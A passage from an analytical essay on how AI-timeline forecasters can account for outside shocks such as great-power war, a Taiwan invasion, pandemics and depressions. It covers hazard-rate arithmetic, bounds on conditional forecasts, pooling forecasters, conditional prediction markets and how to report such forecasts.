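At 3% a year, the chance is 26% over ten years and 45% over twenty. Multiplying the rate by the number of years gives 30% and 60%, which are too high because a period with two wars is counted twice. A chance p over t years corresponds to a yearly hazard rate of h = −ln(1 − p) / t. If the hazard rate changes over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces h·t.

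The table shows the formula's results for several thresholds. The recession and war rates come from simple counts, and the others from the studies discussed below.

| Disruption | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| American recession | 16% | 80% |
| Fall of at least 10% in a country's output or consumption per person | 3.5% | 30% |
| War between great powers | 3.3% | 28% |
| Pandemic as intense as COVID-19 | 2% | 18% |
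| Pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.3% to 1.9% | 3% to 17% |
| World war | 0.9% | 9% |

### Economic disasters and pandemics

The 3.5% figure comes from Robert Barro and José Ursúa's *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), which covers several dozen countries. The average disaster in their data reduced output or consumption by a little over 20% and lasted about three and a half years.

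The 3.5% rate is for a single country, and the disasters cluster around the two world wars and the Depression, so it doesn't give the chance of a worldwide slump. It also includes some events that would hardly matter to a technology forecaster, such as the fall of more than 10% in American output per person after 1944, which happened largely because the government stopped buying weapons. Rich countries have had far fewer disasters since 1950 than before, so 3.5% is probably too high for the United States today. There has been one Great Depression since 1870, which suggests a rate of about 0.6% a year for a slump that severe.

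For pandemics, Marco Marani and colleagues compiled a record of epidemics since 1600 in *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (2021), measuring each epidemic's intensity by the share of the world's population it killed per year. The chance of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza varies about sixfold across their record because epidemics were much more frequent in some periods than in others. They warn that the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic could rise up to threefold in the coming decades as people catch more new diseases from animals. If the rate for a pandemic like COVID-19 tripled from 2% to 6% a year, the ten-year chance would rise from 18% to 45%.

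The record contains no engineered pandemics, so a forecaster has to add that risk by judgement. But COVID-19 hardly slowed the leading AI companies, so for most AI milestones the 1918 row is closer to the right threshold.

### Has war become rarer?

The seven great-power wars are the Crimean War; three wars among France, Austria and Prussia between 1859 and 1871; the two world wars; and the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. None has occurred since the Korean armistice of 1953.

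Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the current peace between great powers is part of a long decline in violence. Great powers fought each other in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. If Pinker is right, a rate of great-power war based on the past two centuries is too high.

Aaron Clauset tested the claim in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that long quiet periods are common even when the underlying risk of war never changes. The peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically convincing evidence of a change. Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) also found no sign that wars had become less deadly once they started.

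The record since 1953 is too short to establish whether the risk of a great-power war has fallen. By the hazard formula, if the risk had stayed at 3.3% a year, the chance of no such war in those 73 years would be 9%. That is low enough to make the old rate doubtful but too high to rule it out. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance would be 48%. Nuclear weapons are a good reason to think the rate has fallen, though they also make the worst case worse. A forecaster could reasonably use anything from 1% to 3% and should check whether the choice changes the result.

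### Estimates for Taiwan

General base rates are of little use for estimating the chance of a particular war that many people already expect. For Taiwan, forecasters can also use prediction markets and forecasting sites, as long as they check which event each question covers.

Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) drew 606 forecasters. Two smaller Metaculus questions cover a full-scale blockade and Chinese control of at least half of Taiwan. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* is settled by the result of the Metaculus invasion question. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* shows the price on Polymarket, where people bet real money.

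| Source | Event | Deadline | Chance | Date of estimate | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 25% | Early 2025 | 6% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | Before 2035 | 35% | Early 2025 | 3% from 2030 |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 32% | Between May 2025 and May 2026 | 8% to 11% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | November 2025 | 12% |
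| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | November 2025 | 14% from 2030 |
| Metaculus | China controls at least half of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 13% | November 2025 | 3% |
| Orrery | Invasion | End of 2027 | 13% | 29 July 2026 | 10% |

For the same deadline, the estimates range from 13% to 40% depending on the event. The lowest figure doesn't suit a forecast about chips, because a failed invasion could also close the factories. The invasion and blockade figures can't be added together, because an invasion would probably involve a blockade. The blockade estimates are also less reliable because they come from only 90 forecasters.

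The Polymarket price looks much lower than the 22% by the end of 2027 that *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes from Manifold. Much of the difference could be due to the passage of time. If the estimated yearly risk stays the same, a 22% chance over two years becomes about 16% over 17 months. Trading was also light, at about $16,000 in the day before the July price, so a few people could have moved the price.

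The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (1 October 2026) reports that American officials consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Chinese President Xi Jinping had told the military to be ready by 2027, which analysts understand as a target for preparedness, not a date for war. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed those preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. The officials also think China wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. They expect the risk to rise if the ruling party wins a fourth term.

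A constant hazard rate is therefore a poor fit. A forecaster might instead use 4% for 2027, 8% for each of the next two years and 3% a year from 2030 to 2035. These rates are judgements, chosen to follow the officials' view of the timing and the lower Metaculus rate after 2030. They add up to 0.20 by the end of 2029 and 0.38 by the end of 2035, which gives an 18% and a 32% chance of an invasion by those dates. Spreading the same total evenly over the nine years would give only 12% by the end of 2029, which would understate the risk to a milestone expected around then.

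### An explicit estimate for AI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made an unusually explicit attempt to put disruptions into an AI forecast. Their 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* is about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten things that must go right by 2043, and three of them concern outside shocks:

| Shock | Chance of avoiding derailment |
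|---|---|
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |
| All three | 60% |

They give separate figures for regulation (70%) and for delays caused by AI itself (90%).

The war figure combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75% chance that such a war would push the milestone past the deadline, for a 30% chance of derailment. The 40% works out to about 2.6% a year, which is within the range that history supports. The depression estimate starts from about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years, and its final figure implies that half of those depressions would push the milestone past the deadline. The 0.5% rate is a seventh of Barro and Ursúa's because it covers only severe depressions, and it is close to the rate implied by one Great Depression since 1870.

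They miscalculate the chance of another pandemic like COVID-19. From a yearly chance of 2%, they put the chance of one in twenty years at 66.8%, but that is the chance of having none (0.98²⁰). The chance of at least one is 33%. The mistake probably matters little to the result, because another COVID-19 would be unlikely to delay AI past 2043. Most of their 10% chance of derailment has to come from worse pandemics.

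### Why the 60% can't be reused for other forecasts

The 60% is the chance that wars, pandemics and depressions don't delay the milestone beyond 2043, as Sanders explained in the online discussion of the paper. It isn't the chance that no major disruption happens, since he and Allyn-Feuer think most such events wouldn't delay the milestone that long. Multiplying the 40% chance of derailment by a further estimate of how often disruptions cause delays would therefore count that step twice.

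The figures also depend on when the milestone would have arrived without the disruption. Suppose a war delays AI by three years. If the milestone was equally likely to arrive at any time in the twenty years before the deadline, the delay makes it miss the deadline in 15% of cases. If it was equally likely to arrive at any time in the last five of those years, the figure is 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that if the milestone comes by 2043, it will most likely come near the end of the period, which leaves little room for delay. Sanders guessed that losing TSMC would delay AI by a few years, and that this might have a 50% chance of pushing a milestone expected near the end of the period past 2043.

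Someone who expects a milestone around 2030 needs much lower figures, because a war that starts after the milestone can't delay it. At 2.6% a year, the chance of a severe war in the next four years is 10%, instead of 40%.

### Replies to the paper

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (not the economist who studied breaks in output trends) objected that avoiding derailment by war isn't a separate event like inventing an algorithm. He saw the 70% as just the factor by which thinking about war lowers the forecast, and argued that it would make equal sense to list considerations that raise the forecast. He agreed that disruptions tend to slow technology down, but added that they also tend to raise very small probabilities because they make the future less certain.

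Another critic used numbers to make the same point, that if one shock can knock AI off course, a different one could put it back. Examples include an international race, a huge investment boom, or scientific breakthroughs by an early, expensive AI. The critic gave each of these a 5% chance, purely as an illustration, which makes a 14% chance of at least one. Including them raised the overall chance of the milestone from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% to 14%. Sanders called it very reasonable to include such scenarios.

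The effect is so large because their forecast was so low. When 99% of futures are off course, even a small chance of rescue outweighs everything else. If a forecast starts at 50%, the 60% figure for outside shocks lowers it to 30%, and a 14% chance of rescue brings it back up to 37%. For forecasters with middling probabilities, delays therefore matter more than shocks that speed AI up, though both matter.

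A third reader doubted the depression figure. Growth in papers, patents and AI model sizes had not visibly slowed after past financial crises, so the reader guessed that perhaps one crisis in ten, rather than one in two, would seriously delay AI. That would raise the chance of avoiding derailment by depression from 95% to 99%. The historical evidence supports a figure below one in two for crises in general. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered only severe depressions, and AI now needs far more money than it did in any earlier crisis.

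### Disruptions cause one another

Multiplying 70%, 90% and 95% seems to assume that wars, pandemics and depressions are independent. Sanders thought they roughly were, because the worst examples of each in the past century seemed unrelated. One reader disagreed, pointing to links from the First World War to the Depression and from the Depression to the Second World War. Troop movements also helped spread the 1918 influenza.

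Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to estimate each risk assuming the others had not happened. If they managed that, multiplying the chances of avoiding each one is correct, even though wars cause depressions. If each figure is instead the total risk from that kind of shock, the chance of at least one derailment depends on how much the risks overlap. It is 30% if the pandemics and depressions all occur in futures where a war has already derailed AI, 40% if the three are independent, and 45% if they never occur together.

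So overlap changes the total by at most ten percentage points, mostly downwards. Its effect on severity is worse, because a war that also causes a depression could both stop chip production and reduce the money available to rebuild it. The delay could then be longer than from either shock alone.

The same problem arises when a forecaster combines base rates from different sources. Barro and Ursúa's 3.5% disaster rate includes many economic collapses caused by the world wars, so adding it to a rate for great-power wars would count those collapses twice.

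### AI progress changes the risks

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risks for a world already on track to build transformative AI. They assumed such a world would face more danger from war and engineered pandemics than today's, but less from natural pandemics. This is reasonable in principle, because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to attack first. But it is hard to keep the assumptions about such a world consistent. One critic noted that an earlier step in the same forecast assumes a massive expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders accepted that their war estimate might be too high because they had relied too much on where factories are today.

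It is also unclear how much AI affects the risk of war. The essay on Taiwan timelines argues that China could well attack before either side takes advanced AI seriously. The reasons American officials gave in October 2026 fit that view, since they concerned military readiness and elections, not AI.

An invented example shows how much a link between the speed of AI progress and the risk of war could matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly over the next ten years. Without a war, the milestone arrives in 80% of the fast futures and 20% of the slow ones, and any war rules it out. If the risk of war is 3% a year in both, the chance of reaching the milestone is 37%. If the risk is 4% in the fast futures and 2% in the slow ones, the chance falls to 35%. Estimating the overall risk correctly matters more than modelling a link of that size.

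### A worked estimate

Suppose the condition is that no outside shock delays the leading AI companies by a year or more. A forecaster in December 2026 could start with the rates for Taiwan used above and add three others: 0.5% a year for a great-power war elsewhere, 0.5% for a severe depression, and 1% for a pandemic at least as bad as the one in 1918. To avoid double counting, each rate should cover only events that an earlier item on the list didn't cause.

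| | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, total hazard | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Other shocks, total hazard | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Chance of at least one shock | 23% | 43% |
| Chance that one causes a long enough delay, if half do | 12% | 24% |

The last row, which halves the total hazard before applying the formula, gives the chance that this condition fails. A forecaster whose condition was "no war, pandemic or depression" would use the row above.

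Taiwan accounts for about two-thirds of the total hazard by 2035, so it deserves most of the forecaster's attention. Halving the Taiwan figures would lower the overall estimate from 43% to 31%, while halving the pandemic rate would lower it by less than three percentage points.

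## How to combine conditional estimates

A forecaster can put bounds on an unconditional forecast without any idea what a disruption would do, as in the first section's invented example. Let F be the probability of the milestone if the condition holds, and p the chance that the condition fails. The lower bound assumes that every failure rules the milestone out, and the upper bound that every failure brings it about in time:

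(1 − p)·F ≤ P(M) ≤ (1 − p)·F + p

If F is 50% and p is 40%, the answer is between 30% and 70%. The distance between the bounds equals p, whatever the value of F.

### Narrowing the bounds

Economists use the same bounds when some people don't answer a survey. If 40% of a sample don't reply and half of those who do say yes, the share of the whole sample who would say yes is between 30% and 70%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that a larger survey wouldn't help, because it would have more missing answers too. Only an assumption about the missing cases can narrow the range, and Manski warns that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. The table shows what a forecaster gains from each assumption when F is 50% and p is 40%.

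| Assumption about disruptions | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 30% to 70% |
| They never help | 30% to 50% |
| They never help, and at worst halve the chance of the milestone | 40% to 50% |
| They lower the chance of the milestone to exactly 20% | 38% |

A range this wide is useful if the decision would be the same at both ends. Forecasters can also use it to judge whether more work on the effect of a disruption is worthwhile. If p is only 5%, even knowing that effect exactly would not change the forecast by more than five percentage points. Many researchers still dislike such wide ranges. Manski recalls that the statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similar worst-case method in 1954 and later judged the ranges it produced too wide to be useful.

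Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that worst-case bounds on probabilities extend to medians and other percentiles, so they also give bounds on dates. If the condition has a 40% chance of failing before the milestone arrives, the unconditional median must lie between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the conditional forecast. The unconditional 90th percentile has no latest possible date, because the milestone might never arrive if the condition fails. This is true whenever the chance of failure is above 10%, so a forecaster needs some view of how long disruptions last to give a 90th percentile.

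### Adding the timing

These bounds don't account for the order of events. A war that starts in 2034 can't delay a milestone that arrived in 2031, so a forecaster who knows roughly when disruptions might start can set much tighter bounds.

In the following example, the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years if nothing disrupts it, so its median is five years and its 90th percentile is nine. Disruptions start at a rate of 3% a year, however fast AI is progressing. If one starts before the milestone arrives, the milestone arrives five years later than it otherwise would. The 3% rate is close to the rate implied by the previous section's 24% chance, over nine years, that an outside shock delays the leading AI companies by a year or more.

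A milestone due in year s arrives on time only if no disruption has started by then, which has a probability of e^(−0.03s). Adding this up over every due date until year t gives:

on time by year t = (0.1 / 0.03) × (1 − e^(−0.03t))

For year five the result is 46.4%. This is the full chance of having the milestone by then, because a milestone delayed by a disruption cannot arrive before year five. Disruptions reduce the chance only slightly because a milestone due in the first five years is at risk for an average of two and a half years. About 7% of those milestones are late, which lowers the original 50% by roughly three and a half percentage points.

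After year five, the late milestones begin to arrive. To arrive late by year t, a milestone must have been due by year t − 5, and a disruption must have come first:

late by year t = 0.1 × (t − 5) − (0.1 / 0.03) × (1 − e^(−0.03(t − 5)))

| Year | Without disruptions | On time | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 46.4% | 0% | 46.4% |
| 9 | 90% | 78.9% | 2.3% | 81.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 86.4% | 3.6% | 90.0% |
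| 15 | 100% | 86.4% | 13.6% | 100% |

The total reaches 50% after 5.4 years, so the median moves by about five months. It reaches 90% just after year ten, so the 90th percentile moves by about one year.

The chance that a disruption starts within ten years is 26%, but the chance that one starts before the milestone is only 14%. A forecaster who applied the five-year delay to the full 26% would estimate an average delay nearly twice as long as it should be.

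### When the condition matters

The next table varies the hazard rate and the effect of a disruption. In the row with a negative delay, a disruption brings the milestone forward by up to two years, but never to a date before the disruption.

| Hazard per year | Effect of a disruption | Chance by year 5 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years later | 49% | 2 months later | 4 months later |
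| 3% | 2 years sooner | 53% | 3 months sooner | 4 months sooner |
| 3% | 2 years later | 48% | 3 months later | 5 months later |
| 3% | 5 years later | 46% | 5 months later | 1 year later |
| 3% | Milestone never arrives | 46% | 5 months later | Never reached |
| 10% | 5 years later | 39% | 1 year 8 months later | 4 years 4 months later |

At a 3% hazard, the median is almost the same whether a disruption delays the milestone by five years or rules it out permanently, but the 90th percentile is very different. A forecaster therefore needs to be specific about the length of the delay only when publishing a range rather than just a median.

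Each row assumes at most one disruption, with a fixed effect. At a 10% hazard a second disruption is quite likely, so the last row is too optimistic. If the effect is uncertain, the forecaster can run the calculation for each possible effect and average the resulting probabilities. For example, if half of the disruptions delay the milestone by five years and the other half bring it forward by two, the effects partly cancel out near the median, which moves later by only about two weeks at a 3% hazard. But they also widen the forecast, and the 90th percentile moves later by about five months.

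Multiplying the hazard rate, the average number of years until the milestone and the delay if a disruption occurs gives a quick estimate of the average delay. In the main example this is 0.03 × 5 × 5 = 0.75 years, or nine months, close to the exact figure of eight months. The undisrupted forecast already has eight years between its 10th and 90th percentiles, so an average delay of this size matters little for most purposes.

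The no-disruption condition matters most when the milestone is far away or the forecaster is otherwise very confident. If the undisrupted date were spread over forty years instead of ten, a disruption would come first in 42% of futures instead of 14%. At a 3% hazard, someone who is sure that an undisrupted milestone would arrive between years four and five would still have to give it a 13% chance of missing year five, entirely because of possible disruption.

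### Supposing and observing

"Suppose no disruption occurs" and "given that no disruption occurred" can lead to different forecasts. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates the difference with an office that has a 0.5% chance of a fire. The fire alarm sounds in 98% of fires and has a 15% chance of sounding when there isn't one. Someone who hears the alarm should raise their estimate of the chance of a fire to 3.2%, while someone who supposes that a malfunction set it off should keep theirs at 0.5%. Both should expect people to leave the building, because people respond to the alarm whatever caused it.

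A forecaster who supposes that no disruption occurs removes disruptions from the future and changes nothing else, as when supposing the malfunction. In the ten-year example, the milestone is then equally likely to arrive at any time.

Learning that no disruption came before the milestone is evidence that the milestone came early. A disruption has less time to come first if the milestone arrives in year one than if it arrives in year nine, so early milestones make up a larger share of the futures in which no disruption came first than of all futures.

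| Forecast | Chance by year 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose no disruption occurs | 50% | 5.0 years |
| Given that none came first, 3% hazard | 54% | 4.6 years |
| Given that none came first, 10% hazard | 62% | 3.8 years |

The difference comes from the words "came first", which favor early milestones. If the forecaster instead learns that no disruption occurred in the whole ten years, early milestones are no longer favored, because every possible future must then be free of disruption for the same length of time. The forecast returns to a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by year five.

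That is true only if disruptions are unrelated to AI progress. In the previous section's example, half of the futures were fast (an 80% chance of the milestone within ten years and a 4% yearly risk of war) and half were slow (20% and 2%). If war were ruled out in every future, the chance of the milestone would be 50%. If we instead learned that the ten years had passed without a war, the chance would be 47%, because peace is evidence that AI was progressing slowly.

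The mixture formula, which weights each case by its probability, needs the "given" version. In the main example, no disruption comes first in 86.4% of futures, and 53.7% of those have the milestone by year five. Multiplying the two gives the correct 46.4%. A forecaster who instead used the 50% estimated by supposing no disruption would get 43%, and would correct for disruption almost twice as much as necessary.

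Most published AI forecasts seem to be the "suppose" kind, including the AI Impacts dates for machine intelligence and the AI Futures Project's 2026 update. Forecasters should use the timing calculation for forecasts like these. The mixture formula is safe when the condition covers a fixed period and the forecaster thinks disruptions have little to do with how fast AI improves.

### Pooling forecasts with different conditions

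Averaging several people's forecasts usually improves accuracy, but only if they all answered the same question. Here three invented forecasters estimate the chance of a milestone by 2035. To make their answers comparable, we assume that a war has a 20% chance of happening and would halve the chance of the milestone, and that a financial crash also has a 20% chance and would cut it by a quarter. Multiplying an estimate that assumes no war by 0.9 (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) allows for war, and multiplying one that assumes no crash by 0.95 (1 − 0.2 × 0.25) allows for a crash. An estimate that assumes neither event can be multiplied by both numbers if the events are independent and their effects multiply.

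| Forecaster | Published figure | Assumes | Allowing for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | No war, no crash | 51% |
| B | 54% | No war | 49% |
| C | 40% | Nothing | 40% |
| Average | 51% | | 47% |

Each published figure describes a different set of futures, so their raw average of 51% isn't an estimate for any one set. The conversion also reduces the apparent disagreement between forecasters A and C, from 20 percentage points in the published figures to 11 once both allow for war and crashes.

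C's figure needs no conversion, but it contains C's own view of the risk of war. Suppose C thinks that a war has a 50% chance, and agrees with the others about its effect. C must then believe that the milestone has a 53% chance without a war and a 27% chance with one. Someone who wants C's view of the technology but not of the war can keep those two figures and change the weights:

0.8 × 53% + 0.2 × 27% = 48%

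This applies Jeffrey's rule, which Gebharter and colleagues describe as the standard way to update a belief when the probability of something it depends on changes. With the new weights, C almost agrees with B, and the group average rises to 49%.

Whether to re-weight C's forecast depends on who knows more about war. If C is an AI engineer with a casual interest in Taiwan, the group should use C's conditional figures and get the chance of war from someone else. If all three opinions about war are equally good, the group can average them to 30% and apply that to everyone's conditional figures, which gives 47% again. Either way, the group needs to ask for the chance of war and the two conditional figures separately, because it can't recover them from C's 40%.

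After averaging a group's estimates, some forecasters push the result towards 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe the psychologist Philip Tetlock's reasoning for this. If ten advisers each give a plan a 70% chance of success because they have all read the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. But if they each relied on different evidence, it should be well above 70%, because their combined evidence is stronger than any one adviser's.

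Extremizing should come after the group has agreed on a condition but before it allows for disruptions. For example, ten engineers with different evidence might each give a milestone a 70% chance if no disruption occurs, and extremizing might raise the group's estimate to 85%. If disruption has a 20% chance and would rule the milestone out, the unconditional forecast is 68%, and it could never exceed 80%, however good the engineers' evidence. Allowing for disruption before extremizing would lower each engineer's 70% to 56%, and extremizing would then count the same disruption risk as ten separate pieces of evidence.

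### Long chains of steps

Forecasters often split an outcome into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. The result is exact if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people rarely manage this, so their estimates for long chains of steps are too low. He calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of passing all six. Trump had passed four by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction market prices implied 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought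 at the start, and Yudkowsky doubts that people can revise their estimates far enough when they only imagine that success.

Yudkowsky adds that people overlook other routes to the same outcome, and that they avoid probabilities close to 100%. The second habit causes large errors in a long chain. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 90% gets about 35%.

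Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving frozen bodies "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman's probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps, and Kaufman saw no other route worth including. Kaufman accepts that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier successes, but argues that two examples can't show that multiplying the probabilities of steps usually fails, and that businesses get decent results when they use this method to estimate how many people will become customers.

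That business example is weaker than it looks, because a company can measure how many people complete each step, and nobody can do that for a new technology. But Kaufman is right that the error is in the probabilities, not in multiplying them.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss whether their ten-step estimate of 0.4% for 2043 is a trick. They say they considered other routes and made each step conditional on the ones before. They also get 41% when they apply the same framework to 2100, so it doesn't always produce tiny numbers. But their figures for 2043 could still be too low, since the fallacy lies in how people estimate each step.

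The same problem can arise in a hazard calculation, where each year without a war is a step. If the yearly risk is definitely 5%, the chance of ten peaceful years is 60%. If the forecaster instead thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero, the average is still 5%, but the chance of ten peaceful years is 67%, because each peaceful year makes the lower risk more plausible. Using a single average rate therefore overstates the chance of at least one war over a long period.

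Long lists of things that could go wrong cause the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding up many slightly exaggerated chances gives a total that is far too high. If five independent disruptions each have a true chance of 10%, the chance of at least one happening is 41%. Someone who estimates each at 15% and adds the estimates gets 75%.

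In AI forecasting, both errors tend to make the forecast too late. A long list of required steps makes the milestone look unlikely, and a long list of possible disruptions makes it look even less likely. Forecasters can guard against this by estimating the overall probability directly before splitting it up. If the direct estimate is far from the one calculated from the parts, at least one is wrong, and the forecaster should find out why before publishing either.

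### Counting a disruption twice

The example at the start used a forecast of 50% without a disruption, 20% with one, and 44% overall. If a reader mistakes the 44% for an undisrupted forecast and adjusts it for disruption again, the result is 39% (0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.2). The second adjustment is nearly as large as the first, and readers can't detect the mistake from the final number alone.

Double counting is harder to notice when a trend already includes the effects of past disruptions. In Nordhaus's data, the average fall in the cost of computing power since 1945 covers several recessions and the dot-com crash. A forecaster who extends that average has already allowed for ordinary recessions and should add only the risk of something worse. A trend fitted to a few good years for AI investment includes no such allowance. It therefore helps to list the disruptions in the years a trend covers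 before correcting it.

### Conditional market prices

Some prediction markets take bets on what will happen if a certain event occurs, and refund every bet if it doesn't. One market might take bets on whether an AI milestone will arrive by 2035 if China invades Taiwan, and another on the same milestone if China doesn't. The difference between the two prices wouldn't measure the effect of an invasion, even if both prices were perfectly accurate.

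Even if war had no effect on AI in the example of fast and slow futures, accurate markets would put the milestone at 59% if there is a war and 47% if there isn't. This is because wars are more common in the fast futures, so a war is evidence of fast progress. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that war speeds AI up. If a war actually halved the chance of the milestone, the prices would be 29% and 47%. That gap of 18 percentage points is smaller than the true effect of 25 points, from 50% down to 25%.

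The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, makes this objection to futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with conditional markets. One example uses two markets on Tesla's share price, one conditional on the board firing Elon Musk and the other on the board keeping him. Traders might expect a lower price after a firing even if they thought a new chief executive would do better, because the firing could reveal that the head of the board hated Musk enough to damage the company.

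Traders on Manifold tested another of Dynomight's examples with imaginary coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always landed heads and a 41% chance of being one that always landed tails. The organiser would flip only the coin with the higher price, and would reveal which kind coin B was before trading closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon bid coin B up to about 90%. They had little to lose, because if coin B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip coin A instead, and they would get their money back.

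In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices like these are badly biased but argues that the bias can be avoided. It arises when decision makers act on information that appeared after traders set the price. Hanson proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing the timing of the decision just before making it, or making some decisions at random.

Those remedies don't work for wars, though they may work for a company board. A government planning an invasion won't announce the date, let its generals bet on it, or decide at random whether to invade. If China did invade Taiwan, traders would learn something about what its leaders had believed, perhaps that the United States was close to a breakthrough in AI. The price of a contract on an AI milestone "if China invades" should reflect that possibility, so forecasters can't use it to isolate the effect of damage to chip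 factories.

None of this is a problem when turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one. The mixture formula needs the chance of the milestone in the futures where a war happens, whatever the reason, and an accurate market gives that chance. In the example where war has no effect, weighting 59% and 47% by the chances of war and peace gives the correct 50%. The causal effect matters to someone deciding whether to build chip factories outside Taiwan, or estimating how much AI progress a peace agreement would protect.

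In practice, markets on unlikely conditions are often inaccurate. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, pays $1 if the milestone arrives, and is refunded if the condition isn't met. If the contract should be priced at 80 cents, buying it earns 60% on average when the condition is met. But if the condition has only a 20% chance, the expected gain is 12%, and the trader may have to wait four years for it. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn 17% over the same period, so a sensible trader would leave the wrong price alone.

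## How to report a conditional forecast and score it afterwards

These calculations give a forecaster at least three figures: the chance of the milestone without a disruption, the chance with one, and the overall chance. Forecasters disagree about which to publish.

The AI Futures Project publishes only a forecast that assumes no disruption, which it considers more informative than guessing at slowdowns. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters who leave out shocks should say so and estimate how likely those shocks are. It cites the group's earlier forecasts as an example of the omission. The group's August 2026 update states that its forecast is conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, but does not estimate the chance that this condition will fail.

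### Who will use the forecast

The undisrupted figure suits a researcher who wants to test whether, if computing power grows as expected, AI improves as a model predicts. An allowance for war would make the comparison less clear.

A government deciding whether to restrict AI also needs a forecast that assumes it won't. Suppose a forecaster thinks a dangerous system has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, then lowers this to 40% because the government will probably restrict AI. Officials who see only the 40% might decide that the risk is too low to justify restrictions, even though the estimate is lower only because restrictions are likely.

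An investor or a student choosing a career can't prevent a war or pass a law, so they need the overall chance of an outcome. Someone planning chip factories outside Taiwan needs to know what would happen to AI if there were a war. The essay calls for forecasts of this because the discussions it found were more than two years old.

The AI Futures Project's approach therefore works well for government slowdowns, which some of the project's readers can control, but the argument for it is much weaker for wars, pandemics and crashes, which almost none of them can. A forecaster could allow for these outside shocks while still assuming that governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI down.

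A bad guess about shocks would spoil the forecast only if the forecaster published a shock-adjusted figure in place of the undisrupted one. If the forecaster publishes both, readers who disagree about the chance of war can use their own estimate.

### Interest rates, populations and the climate

The Bank of England forecasts inflation and growth on the assumption that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, points out that when the committee that sets interest rates doesn't share the markets' expectations, the published forecast doesn't fully reflect the committee's own view of the economy.

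The Bank states its assumption and regularly publishes a second version in which rates stay constant, but readers can miss both. In November 2022, markets expected the Bank's rate to rise from 3% to about 5.25%. On that assumption, the Bank forecast a recession lasting until the middle of 2024, and the press announced the longest recession on record. The governor said the same day that rates would probably rise by less than markets expected, and the version with rates held at 3% showed a shorter, milder recession.

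Bernanke recommended publishing more alternative scenarios, putting less emphasis on the central forecast and warning readers clearly whenever the committee disagrees with an assumption. He warned that if the committee instead quietly adjusted the forecast to offset an assumption it doubts, it would mislead markets about the interest rates it has in mind. Similarly, if an AI forecaster moves a "no disruption" date later because of a vague worry about war, readers can no longer tell what the date assumes.

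The economist Laura Coroneo suggests a different solution in *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025). If a central bank can't reveal the interest rates it expects, she would prefer it to let its model predict them, which makes the forecast unconditional. AI forecasters could likewise have their models generate wars and crashes at random. Economists have decades of data on how interest rates respond to inflation, but nobody has comparable data on wars that close chip factories, so such a model would still depend on someone's judgement about the chance of war. The forecaster should publish that judgement separately.

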